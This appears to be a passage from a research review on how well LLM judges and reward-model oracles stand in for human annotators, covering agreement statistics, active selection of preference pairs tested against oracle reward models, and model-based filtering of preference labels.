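Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the annotators than on the items. Their main evidence is that students' disagreement on items in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with their disagreement on the same items in the other. But two labels per item are too few to support their conclusion. For example, half of the items could be toss-ups, on which two people disagree 50% of the time, and half could be clear, on which they disagree 10% of the time. The items would then matter a great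 deal, but the correlation between disagreements in two independent rounds would be only 0.04 / 0.21 = 0.19, because one pair of labels is a poor measure of how divisive an item is.

The model labels came from eight open models with at most 8 billion parameters. In one test, the researchers labelled whichever response a model predicted better from the conversation as the one it preferred. These labels agreed moderately with the human labels, though less than people agreed with each other, and larger models' labels agreed more. In another test, the researchers prompted four of the models to judge the responses. Three models' judgements had correlations of 0.2 to 0.25 with people's, and the smallest model's had none.

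The models agreed with each other much more than the students did, with a kappa above 0.8 for every pair except one, which reached 0.75. Models tuned to follow instructions also agreed with their untuned versions more than with people, although they had almost certainly seen this dataset in training. Dsouza and Kovatchev think this consistency makes model labels more reliable for training, but less diverse. Consistency makes the labels more reliable only if the models agree on correct answers, and the research on correlated errors found that models also share errors.

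The size of the gap between people and models probably doesn't apply to current LLM judges. These models were small, and a response's surprisal measures how likely the model is to write it, not whether the model would judge it to be good.

### How agreement varies with the question

Agreement between people and a single model can vary a lot from one criterion to the next. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test by Koutcheme and colleagues in which GPT-4 and human experts assessed the same feedback on 150 requests for programming help. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.48 on whether the feedback named every problem, 0.40 on whether it avoided inventing problems, and 0.22 on whether it named at least one. In another test the paper describes, on feedback for school essays, a small Mistral model's ratings correlated with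 people's at an average of 0.37 across five qualities, but at 0.61 for overall helpfulness. Llama 2's ratings barely correlated with people's on any of the five.

Some of the variation arises because people and models answer different questions about the same items. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested LLM judges on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human scores. The human annotators looked at five summaries at a time and used a five-point scale. The LLM judges scored summaries singly or in pairs, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and only one of the three papers used the original definition of fluency. Since Dsouza and Kovatchev's students often gave different answers when the format changed, an LLM judge could match people's preferences exactly and still appear to disagree with them.

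Annotators' expertise probably matters too, but it usually varies with the task. For example, AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers judged answers to everyday instructions, while studies with experts tend to use specialised material. Measuring the effect of expertise would require novices, experts and models to label the same items in the same format.

### What an agreement rate leaves out

An agreement rate depends partly on how often two annotators would agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this with the formula (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. In AlpacaFarm the simulator matched the human majority on 65% of pairs. With two equally common options, c is 50% and kappa is 0.30. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students had three options, which they chose 43%, 37% and 20% of the time, so c is 36%. Their 59% agreement therefore gives a kappa of 0.36, which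 is higher than AlpacaFarm's despite the lower raw figure. (The 0.40 that they report also gives partial credit for near misses.)

Chance agreement is highest when one answer dominates. Two annotators who each call 90% of responses acceptable at random will agree on 82% of them. This may also help explain GPT-4's low kappa on whether feedback named at least one problem. If nearly all the feedback named one, chance agreement was high, and a few disagreements would have been enough to make kappa low.

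Kappa doesn't show whether the remaining errors are random or systematic, which matters more when comparing methods. Two hypothetical simulators could each agree with people on 70% of the pairs in an existing dataset. One picks the response people prefer, except on a random 30% of pairs. The other always picks the longer response, which people happen to prefer in 70% of these pairs.

A researcher uses both simulators to compare two data methods. Method A improves the model's answers without changing their length, so they are longer than the baseline's half the time. Method B makes the answers slightly worse, and longer than the baseline's on 80% of prompts. If people prefer a method's answer with probability w, the random simulator will prefer it with probability 0.7w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.4w. The win rates against the baseline are then:

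| Method | People | Simulator with random errors | Simulator that prefers length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 54% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 48% | 80% |

The random simulator shrinks A's lead from 15 points to 6, so the researcher needs about six times as many comparisons to detect it, but A still ranks above B. The length simulator puts B ahead by 30 points, and collecting more labels would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. The length simulator would also agree with people less often on the new outputs. If people's choices between B and the baseline are unrelated to length, it agrees with them on 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 47% of pairs, while the random simulator still agrees on 70%.

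Real simulators make both random and systematic errors, but there is good evidence that much of the error is systematic. *TIGER* (2026), which trains models to suggest research ideas that suit a particular researcher, fitted separate reward models, all starting from the same base model, to the labels of three language models and two PhD researchers. Random errors largely average out when a reward model learns from many labels, so if the language models' labels were just noisier versions of the researchers' labels, the reward models trained on them should have predicted the researchers' choices fairly well.

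A reward model trained on either of the two researchers' labels predicted the other researcher's choices 75% of the time, while reward models trained on the language models' labels predicted the researchers' choices 46% to 67% of the time. A reward model trained on one language model's labels predicted another language model's choices 76% to 91% of the time. The language models therefore seem to share preferences that differ from the researchers'. But with only two researchers, their agreement may just mean that they happen to have similar preferences.

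In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a research goal and the results so far, asked which direction to pursue next, and compared the choices with directions that human authors had written. They count unstable choices separately from stable disagreements with the human authors. The stable disagreements largely persisted when they varied the prompts, and different models shared some of them. They don't treat the human authors' choices as correct, so a stable disagreement is a difference in preference and not necessarily a mistake.

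A systematic error in a model's scores doesn't always reverse a comparison. Chen and colleagues had three researchers and a language model score the same feedback on students' programming answers, some of it written by the model and some by nine teaching assistants. The model scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did, but the researchers also rated that feedback above the assistants' on average.

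### Experts and models judging safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models with people to test whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones, which they would need to do to automate such research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of the researchers, who scored it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

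At first, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion alone didn't help, with agreement at 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, researchers from the other discussion agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from these confident judgements, keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limiting how often each proposal could appear. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that other researchers match the label 77% of the time. That estimate often combines scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

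The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of pairs, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance. Because there were so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so even 60% is only narrowly distinguishable from guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

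The design may exaggerate the gap between people and models. The human figure comes from researchers who had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Opus 4.6 had also filtered the proposals for quality before any person saw them. This probably removed many proposals that a similar model would have recognised as weak, leaving pairs that were harder for models to judge.

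Some of the models' errors were systematic. The rubric said not to focus on how well each proposal answered its motivating question, but the models did this anyway when two proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18 pairs, compared with the 9 expected from guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points, or about three pairs. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that some apparent poor judgement is a specific bias that a different prompt can reduce.

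### Human disagreement as information

Baig and colleagues also recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% the text had confused both. More careful reading would prevent many of these mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% from different views of a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to weigh them. Experiments might eventually settle the disputes about techniques, but people who value novelty differently can disagree without either being wrong.

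A majority vote discards information about how divided people were. If 60% of people prefer response A, the Bradley–Terry formula puts the gap between the two responses' scores at ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If 95% prefer it, the gap is 2.94. After a vote, both pairs carry the same label. A simulator that always returned the majority's choice would agree perfectly with the voted labels, but its output would not show which pairs had divided people.

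Disagreement between models is a poor substitute for disagreement between people, at least among the small models that Dsouza and Kovatchev tested. The models' disagreement on each pair had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the students' disagreement. The students' disagreement was itself a noisy measure, which limits how high the correlation could be. Still, a researcher who used these models' disagreements to find contentious pairs would mostly have found the wrong ones.

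Human disagreement can also make a simulator look better than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues cite Elangovan and colleagues, who show that correlations between automatic and human scores may be inflated when the human labels are very uncertain. A fairer test would collect several human labels for each item, sample the simulator several times, and compare how the answers split. A simulator that splits 70:30 on the pairs where people split 70:30 is a better stand-in than one that only matches the majority.

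### When the model's label is better

Defenders of simulated annotators reply that human labels are a poor standard, because people also make mistakes and have biases. This is true, so when a person and a model disagree, the model is not always wrong. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students contradicted their own ratings, and Baig and colleagues' experts misread proposals. If a question has a checkable answer, such as whether a calculation is right, labels should be compared with that answer rather than with anyone's opinion. This comparison can show whether a model that checks every step is more accurate than a person in a hurry, as it may well be.

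A model can also estimate people's average opinion better than one person can. Suppose that individual ratings of a response vary around the average opinion with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that a model's rating is always 0.5 points too high. The expected squared error is 1 for one person's rating and 0.25 for the model's. Averaging four people's ratings matches the model's error, and averaging five reduces it to 0.2.

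Despite this advantage, the model's labels can give a worse comparison of methods when the researcher averages over many responses. With one human rating for each of 1,000 responses, independent errors mostly cancel, and the average has a standard error of about 0.03 points. The model's average is still 0.5 points too high. If the model overrates two methods equally, the comparison between them is unaffected. If it overrates only one, perhaps because that method produces longer answers, the comparison is off by the full 0.5 points.

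A simulator used to test whether people will prefer a method's output should reproduce human biases. If people like confident answers more than they should, their labels are biased as a measure of accuracy but not of preference. A simulator that ignored confidence might give better labels for training an accurate assistant, but it would be worse at predicting which assistant people will choose.

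## Choosing which pairs to label: active selection tested on an oracle reward model

Active selection means choosing which pairs to label by estimating how much the model would learn from each one. The developer requests labels for the most promising pairs, retrains the model and repeats, rather than labelling whatever pairs come up, such as two random responses from the current model. If this works, the developer needs fewer human labels to train an equally good model. But most of the evidence for it in language models comes from experiments without human annotators, and often the same reward model labels the pairs and scores the result.

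### Why close pairs look informative

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, derive the value of a label from the Bradley–Terry formula. If an annotator would prefer response A with probability p, the information in the label is proportional to p(1 − p) times a term that grows with the difference between the two responses' features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a pair that would split annotators evenly, 0.09 for a 90:10 split and about 0.01 for a 99:1 split. Shen and colleagues compare a 99:1 pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the same intuition, that near-ties are the most ambiguous pairs and therefore worth labeling.

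Selection rules apply this idea in different ways. Entropy sampling takes the pairs whose predicted p is closest to 0.5. D-optimal design, which Shen and colleagues recommend, selects a batch of pairs whose predicted p is fairly close to 0.5 but which differ from one another, so that the labels don't all provide the same information. Other rules select pairs for which the model's estimate of p is uncertain.

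### Why a reward model replaces the annotators

Comparing selection rules is expensive with human annotators because each rule needs its own labels. Each rule picks different pairs and so trains a different model, which then writes new responses that nobody has labelled. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared four methods that collect labels during training, with three runs per method at each of three model sizes and up to 50,000 labels per run. Human annotators would have had to provide up to 1.8 million labels, which would have cost $540,000 at AlpacaFarm's price of about 30 cents each, not including evaluation of the finished models.

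The usual substitute, an oracle reward model, comes from research on overoptimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to measure how real quality changes as a model is optimised harder against an imperfect reward model. Each measurement would have needed many human labels, because the differences are small, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a small reward model and scored the results with the gold one.

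The gold score rose and then fell. When they chose the best of n responses, it followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far the chosen responses differ from the starting model's), and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). They found the formula using up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

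Gao and colleagues were studying how an imperfect copy departs from its original under optimisation, so their gold model didn't have to share people's preferences. Active selection depends more on the annotator, since the number of labels a method saves depends on how much each label reveals. It therefore matters a lot that their gold model always preferred the response with the higher score, however small the difference. They had tried sampling the labels, but this gave noisier results.

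### How SEA chooses a pair

Liu and colleagues' method is called SEA, for Sample-Efficient Alignment. It trains 20 small reward models, or heads, on top of one frozen language model. The heads start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to agree on familiar kinds of response and differ on unfamiliar ones. SEA handles each prompt in four steps:

1. The language model in training writes 20 candidate responses.
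2. SEA picks one head at random and takes the response with that head's highest score. This is Thompson sampling, a standard technique for choosing among uncertain options. It acts on one plausible guess at a time, so any response that might be the best has some chance of selection.
3. Each head predicts the probability that this response would beat each of the other candidates. SEA takes the candidate for which the 20 predictions have the highest variance.
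4. The oracle labels the pair, and SEA updates the heads and the language model.

After the first 1,000 samples, SEA also uses its own heads to label about 30% of the language model's training data, so it queries the oracle less.

The variance rule in step 3 favors pairs on which the heads disagree, whether or not the two responses are nearly tied. If all 20 heads predict 0.5, the variance is zero, so the rule gives no reason to label the pair. If half predict 0.1 and half predict 0.9, the variance is 0.16, even though people might agree unanimously on the answer. But the rule still tends to select pairs with an average prediction near 0.5, because the variance of predictions with mean m cannot exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.25 when m is 0.5 and about 0.05 when m is 0.95. As training resolves the easy disagreements between heads, the pairs that remain uncertain are increasingly likely to be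 close ones.

Liu and colleagues designed this rule for paid annotators. For a live product, they recommend choosing both responses by Thompson sampling, so that users don't see poor ones. In their tests, the final model improved more slowly with that method, or with choosing both responses purely for uncertainty, than with the rule for paid annotators.

### Results with Skywork as the oracle

The task was to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The oracle was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked at the top of a public leaderboard for reward models. It labelled the training pairs and also determined the final win rates against reference summaries.

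SEA beat passive training at every model size and with each of three training losses. It needed between a fifth and a half as many labels to reach the same win rate as passive online training, in which the oracle labels random pairs of the current model's responses. The rival method APL, which chooses pairs by the gap between their estimated rewards, learned much faster than passive training on the smallest model but only about as fast on the largest. XPO, the other rival, changes the training loss to encourage unfamiliar responses. It had a small advantage over passive training on the smallest model but fell behind it on the larger ones.

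These results are good evidence that SEA learns Skywork's preferences from fewer labels. They can't show whether people would prefer SEA's summaries, or how often people agree with Skywork, because Skywork was also the judge.

### A different simulator changed the ranking

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle is deterministic and so lacks the randomness of human choices. They ran a second test with GPT-4o-mini as the annotator, using only the 1-billion-parameter model. SEA again learned fastest and had the best final result. APL improved quickly at first but ended below passive online training, while XPO ended above it.

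Liu and colleagues describe the rivals' results as the opposite of those in the main experiment. The reversal is clearest for APL, which had done well at the same model size with Skywork. XPO had already been slightly ahead of passive training at that size, so its result is a reversal only compared with the larger models. Still, a developer choosing between APL and passive training would have picked APL after the first test and passive training after the second.

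The second test makes it less likely that SEA's lead depends on Skywork's particular preferences, but it is weak evidence about people. If the ranking of the four online methods under the second simulator had been random, SEA would still have come first one time in four. The averages are also uncertain because each method was run only three times. A 95% interval from three runs extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average, compared with about 2 for a large sample. The learning curves were also more variable with GPT-4o-mini, so luck may explain part of APL's reversal.

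GPT-4o-mini also has different preferences from Skywork and applies them less consistently, and either difference could have hurt APL. Liu and colleagues could have separated these effects by having Skywork choose with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, which would have kept its preferences but made its labels noisy. Tuning might matter too, since they chose at least one of SEA's settings through a search but ran APL and XPO with the settings recommended in the original papers.

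### Who labels and who scores in other studies

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) chooses pairs by how training on them would change the language model's own parameters. It favours pairs whose effects differ from those of pairs already labelled. In each round it selected 50 pairs from 3,000. The two tasks, Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, had human labels only for the original responses, so a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project labelled the new ones. The same reward model also scored the trained models on 100 prompts per task.

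Lin and colleagues argue that a higher score indicates better alignment with people because the reward model learned from human labels. This is reasonable for responses like those in the reward model's training data, but Gao and colleagues' curves show why it becomes less reliable as training moves a model away from such responses. *ActiveDPO* generally had the highest scores. APL did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, so its rank seems to depend on the model being trained as well as on the annotator. Lin and colleagues also expect active methods to perform similarly on very noisy data, which is a good reason to test them with annotators as noisy as people.

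Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, with five runs of each. Open reward models supplied the labels and defined the correct answers. They measured how well each trained reward model ranked 500 responses per prompt, and how highly the oracle scored its top choice. D-optimal design performed best and most consistently. The comparison is more thorough than Liu and colleagues' second test, but it has the same circularity.

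Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, used GPT-4o-mini to label the pairs and GPT-4o to judge the results. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may share preferences. Active selection usually beat random selection by the end of training, although Mehta and colleagues call the results somewhat noisy and could do only a few runs. Their quiz task is less circular because it has known answers. On that task, active selection increased how often a model declined to answer when its answer would have been wrong, although the rate stayed low.

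*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) separated labelling from scoring more fully. The language model Qwen 3 235B labelled responses from a pool of 30 models, and public benchmarks scored the models trained with DPO on those labels. Random pairs improved the average benchmark score by 4.6 points. Established active methods did worse than random selection. Double Thompson sampling, which picks two responses that both look good, improved the score by 2.3 points. A new rule, DRTS, which pairs a likely best response with a likely worst one, improved it by 12.7 points.

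One of the four benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2, relies on a language model's preferences and accounts for much of that gain. Without it, the average gains are 8.3 points for DRTS, 3.6 for random pairs and 1.9 for double Thompson sampling, so the ranking of the three methods doesn't depend on that judge. Melikidze and colleagues explain that large differences in quality give a clearer training signal. Double Thompson sampling produced pairs with average scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5, while DRTS pairs averaged 4.75 and 1.97.

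The argument for close pairs concerns estimating a reward model's parameters, whereas DPO trains the language model directly, so this result doesn't contradict it. When Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models instead, selecting pairs only for uncertainty worked about as well as DRTS and slightly better than random selection. The value of a close pair therefore depends on whether the labels will train a reward model or the language model itself.

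The choice of annotator also affected the results here. A newer Skywork reward model scored higher than Qwen on a reward-model benchmark, but language models trained on Skywork's labels performed significantly worse in early experiments, so Melikidze and colleagues kept Qwen. Qwen's labels matched human labels 62.7% of the time on one dataset.

| Study | Source of labels | Source of final scores | People judged the outputs |
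|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, main test | Skywork reward model | Same reward model | No |
| Lin and colleagues | OpenAssistant reward models | Same reward models | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Open "golden" reward models | Same reward models | No |
| Mehta and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, and known answers for quiz questions | No |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen 3 235B | Public benchmarks | No |

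### What a perfectly consistent oracle hides

Active selection is unusually sensitive to the choice of annotator because it often seeks out close pairs. People label these pairs least consistently, while a deterministic oracle labels them as consistently as any others. Some LLM judges are also scored in a way that removes ties. When Qwen gave whole-number scores in Melikidze and colleagues' tests, 14.7% of pairs tied. They switched to an average weighted by the probability of each score, which removed the ties and agreed slightly better with existing labels. This is useful for producing training data, but it means the simulated annotator always has a preference, even where a person might have none.

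A hypothetical example shows how this can exaggerate the benefit of active selection. Suppose a response's true score lies between 0 and 8, and an annotator can compare it with reference responses whose scores the researcher knows. If the annotator is a deterministic oracle, each comparison with a reference at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range. Six such comparisons narrow it to 0.125. With randomly chosen references, the same precision takes about 127 comparisons.

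Now suppose the annotator is a person who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Even a perfectly matched reference provides only 0.25 units of information per comparison, so the standard error after n comparisons is 2/√n. Reducing it to 0.0625 takes 1,024 comparisons. If the true score is 4 and the references are random, the average information falls to about 0.12, and the same precision takes about 2,124 comparisons.

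| Annotator | Comparisons needed, chosen references | Comparisons needed, random references | Reduction from choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic oracle | 6 | 127 | 21-fold |
| Person following Bradley–Terry | 1,024 | 2,124 | 2-fold |

A reward model has far more than one unknown, so these ratios don't apply to SEA. But they suggest that the savings measured with a deterministic oracle are probably larger than what a developer would get with human annotators. Bradley–Terry noise doesn't reverse the advantage of close pairs in this example, because the formula for their information already accounts for that noise.

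A difference in preferences can do more damage. In the earlier invented example, the simulator scored responses as Q + 0.5L and people scored them as Q − 0.2L, where Q is quality and L is a stylistic trait. Suppose one response in every pair has 0.4 more of the trait, and differences in Q are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The simulator and people then disagree on 14% of all pairs, but on 50% of pairs whose simulator scores differ by at most 0.2. When quality is nearly equal, the trait determines the label, so a rule that selects close pairs also selects those on which the simulator is most likely to disagree with people.

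### Tests with human labels

Some studies from 2026 use human labels, but none fully tests active selection for a language model that writes its own responses. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) has the most informative design, although its task is detecting hate speech on TikTok rather than choosing between responses. Six annotators recruited through Prolific labelled a pool of 3,800 items, and several people labelled each item in a separate test set of 1,200. The researchers then compared active and random selection, each with human labels and with labels from a language model, using at most 530 labels. They could therefore see whether active selection has the same advantage with both kinds of annotator.

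The design is affordable because the items stay the same, so one round of human labelling serves every selection rule. Researchers can do something similar with an existing preference dataset by hiding its human labels and revealing only those for the pairs a rule selects. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* includes tests on real preference datasets. Such tests are useful for reward models, but they can't cover the new responses a language model generates during training.

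*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), a study of simulated control tasks, used a deterministic oracle in its main experiments and existing crowdworker labels in one additional experiment. The researchers suspect that the crowd's labels combine several preferences, which their algorithms may be unable to represent. They limit their main claim to a single annotator and leave groups of annotators for later work. The claim therefore doesn't cover most preference datasets for language models, which come from groups.

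A small human study could check the most doubtful assumption, that the oracle stands in for people as well on the pairs SEA selects as on random ones. Three people would label each of 200 pairs that SEA selected and 200 random pairs of responses from the same model. The 1,200 labels would cost about $360 at AlpacaFarm's price. If the oracle matched the human majority on 70% of the random pairs but only 55% of the selected ones, the 15-point gap would be well above the margin of error of about 9 points. Such a gap would mean that SEA selects pairs on which the oracle is a particularly poor substitute for people.

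## Filtering preference data: who checks the filter

Active selection happens before anyone labels a pair, whereas filtering happens afterwards, when a developer suspects that some labels are wrong. A filter finds the suspect pairs and either drops them or flips them, swapping the chosen and rejected responses. For large datasets, developers usually use a model to find the labels that look wrong, and often use another model to judge whether the filtered data is better.

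### How filters find suspect pairs

The simplest filter has an LLM judge score both responses and treats the label as wrong if the rejected response scores higher. A committee filter has several reward models vote on each label. A transitivity filter takes many comparisons between answers to the same prompt and drops those that create loops, such as A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

A reward-gap filter uses the difference between a reward model's two scores:

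gap = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

Suppose a prompt asks about the symptoms of caffeine withdrawal. One answer explains that the body produces more adrenaline, and the other lists tiredness, headaches and poor concentration. The annotator chose the first, but a reward model scores it 1.2 and the other 2.0. The gap is −0.8, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 31%. A filter that drops the fifth of pairs with the lowest gaps would probably drop this one, but we can't tell from the gap whether the annotator or the model was wrong.

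Developers also use score gaps when they build pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring several responses to each prompt with the open model gpt-oss-120b, pairing the highest scorer with the lowest, and selecting pairs with large differences. Such gaps carry some information about human preferences. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), human agreement rose from 72% on the pairs where the judge was least confident to 90% where it was most confident. But a filter that drops close pairs removes genuine disagreements as well as mistakes.

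### A benchmark of 13 filters

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 filters in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Eight of the filters look for wrong labels using GPT-4o, the reward gap or a committee of six public reward models. The other five use rules of thumb, such as how many topic tags a prompt has or how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. Yeh and Li applied each filter to Anthropic-HH, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2, which have between 8,677 and 160,800 training pairs each. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each filtered dataset and compared the resulting model with the same model trained on the unfiltered data.

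GPT-4o compared answers to 200 test prompts per dataset. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which the model trained on filtered data won or tied. A reward model called URM scored the answers separately. The table shows six of the filters, with win-tie rates averaged over the four datasets.

| Filter | Treatment of suspect pairs | Average win-tie rate (GPT-4o) | Datasets on which URM scored it above no filtering |
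|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, majority vote | Drop | 72% | 4 of 4 |
| Prediction difficulty gap | Drop | 71% | 2 of 4 |
| Prompts with most tags | Keep 6,000 prompts | 68% | 3 of 4 |
| Reward gap | Drop | 67% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-4o judge | Drop | 59% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-4o judge | Flip | 57% | 0 of 4 |

The majority-vote committee did best overall, and dropping pairs generally worked better than flipping them. Yeh and Li then tested this filter with seven more training algorithms and four more base models. Across all eight algorithms and four datasets, URM rated the filtered version better in 30 of 32 cases. With the four other base models, it did so in only 11 of 16.

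The two scorers gave different results on whether filtering helps. Across the 13 filters and four datasets, the win-tie rate was above 50% in 45 of 52 cases, but URM scored the filtered version above the unfiltered one in only 22. Ties may explain part of this difference. A model that wins 30% of comparisons, ties 30% and loses 40% has a win-tie rate of 60%, even though it loses more often than it wins.

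### Were the scorers related to the filters?

The same version of GPT-4o, with the same prompt, served as both a filter and the judge of the win-tie rate. The GPT-4o filter that drops pairs ranked twelfth of 13 on Anthropic-HH, eleventh on HelpSteer2 and fourth on the other two datasets, lower than it should have if shared preferences had dominated the results. Yeh and Li found that, on pairs where GPT-4o and the committee disagreed, GPT-4o often had to choose between two harmful responses. It therefore kept about half of those pairs, while the committee, whose votes were split, dropped more of them. Using one model as both filter and judge is a reason to distrust a high score, though these rankings show that it doesn't guarantee one.

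Yeh and Li describe URM as held out because it wasn't on the winning committee, but it is related to models that were. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list URM among the derivatives of their company's earlier Skywork reward models, which share a base model or training data with the originals. The committee included a Skywork model and at least three derivatives. URM ranked the majority-vote filter first on all four datasets, whereas GPT-4o ranked it first only on HelpSteer2, as we would expect if URM shared the committee's preferences. However, OffsetBias, a reward model not listed as a derivative, also ranked the filter first on all four, so the filter's lead probably doesn't depend on the Skywork connection alone.

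Other recent tests link training and evaluation in similar ways. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on a selected 5% of Anthropic-HH. One OpenAssistant reward model scored the training responses, and a larger one from the same project scored the trained models. *TUR-DPO* includes a simple control for this problem. It replaced the model that checked facts during training with one built on different data and found the same overall trends, though the two models could still share a bias.

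Yeh and Li also used the final score to choose the settings of some filters in PrefCleanBench. For the reward-gap filters and similar filters based on prediction difficulty, they tried dropping 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of pairs and reported the best result. With 200 prompts, each win-tie rate has a standard error of about 3 points. If the four settings were equally good and their errors independent, picking the highest would raise the reported rate by about 3 points through luck.

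A better score also doesn't show that a filter found wrong labels. The filter that keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags doesn't use the labels, yet GPT-4o ranked it first on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. It may have helped by removing poor prompts. When Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the committee rejected on HelpSteer2, many of the prompts were greetings, vague questions or requests that lacked necessary information. None of the 13 filters drops pairs at random, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the gain comes from training on less data.

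Yeh and Li did include a human check on outputs. For 50 Anthropic-HH prompts, people and GPT-4o each compared answers from the model trained on committee-filtered data with answers from the model trained on unfiltered data. Yeh and Li describe the agreement between people and GPT-4o as high but give no figure, and they don't say which model people preferred. That preference would have been more useful to report, because it would have tested the filter as well as the GPT-4o judge. They acknowledge that their scores can't show how many wrong labels a filter catches or how many correct ones it discards.

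### People checking kept and flipped pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested a filter's decisions more directly. They collected 40 million public preference pairs to train reward models, far too many for people to check. Fewer than 20 annotators verified a small part of the data. The team trained one reward model only on human-verified labels, and another on labels from language models that had seen similar human-labelled examples. The final filter kept a pair if the first reward model and either the second one or a group of LLM judges agreed with the pair's original label. The team also tried flipping the labels on the pairs the filter rejected.

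They then drew random samples of kept and flipped pairs and measured how often people agreed with the filter's decisions. Agreement meant that people accepted the original label of a kept pair or rejected the original label of a flipped one. They repeated the test with older Skywork reward models as filters, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama version that had been SEA's oracle.

| Model used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
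|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork, Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models together | 71% | 60% |
| New model trained on LLM labels | 78% | 79% |
| New model trained on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models together | 86% | 92% |

Of every 100 labels the older 8B model flipped, 57 became right and 43 became wrong, so it was only slightly better than flipping at random. Combining it with the 27B model didn't help, as one would expect if related models make similar mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues give no sample size for this test, but even with 100 flipped pairs per filter, the difference between 57% and 92% would be far outside the margin of error.

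These figures may also explain why dropping disputed labels beat flipping them in PrefCleanBench. If a filter with the older 8B model's figures disputed 20% of a dataset's labels, people would agree with 64% of the original labels, 67% after flipping and 69% after dropping. With the final filter's figures, those shares would be 70%, 87% and 86%. Flipping gives more accurate labels than dropping only if the filter is right more often about the labels it flips than about those it keeps. That was true of the final filter but not of the older models, which are similar to those on Yeh and Li's committee.

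Human labels contributed much of the improvement. After eight rounds of an earlier version of the process, reward models trained on the filtered and flipped data averaged 83.0 on public benchmarks, compared with 74.5 for the same procedure without human guidance and 72.2 without any filtering. The improvement also depended on how annotators worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the benchmark average by 0.4 points, but the gain was 3.2 points when they also had written guidance for each pair and could use search engines and language models.

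That guidance makes the human check less independent than it looks. Language models drafted the criteria for each pair, and annotators could ask language models for help but had to make the final decision themselves. People working without such tools matched the team's verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. If the same team also judged the kept and flipped pairs, the 86% and 92% partly measure how well the filter learned that team's standards. The human check is still much better evidence than agreement with another reward model, though it covers the labels, not the answers of a chat model trained on them.

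### Consistency and correctness

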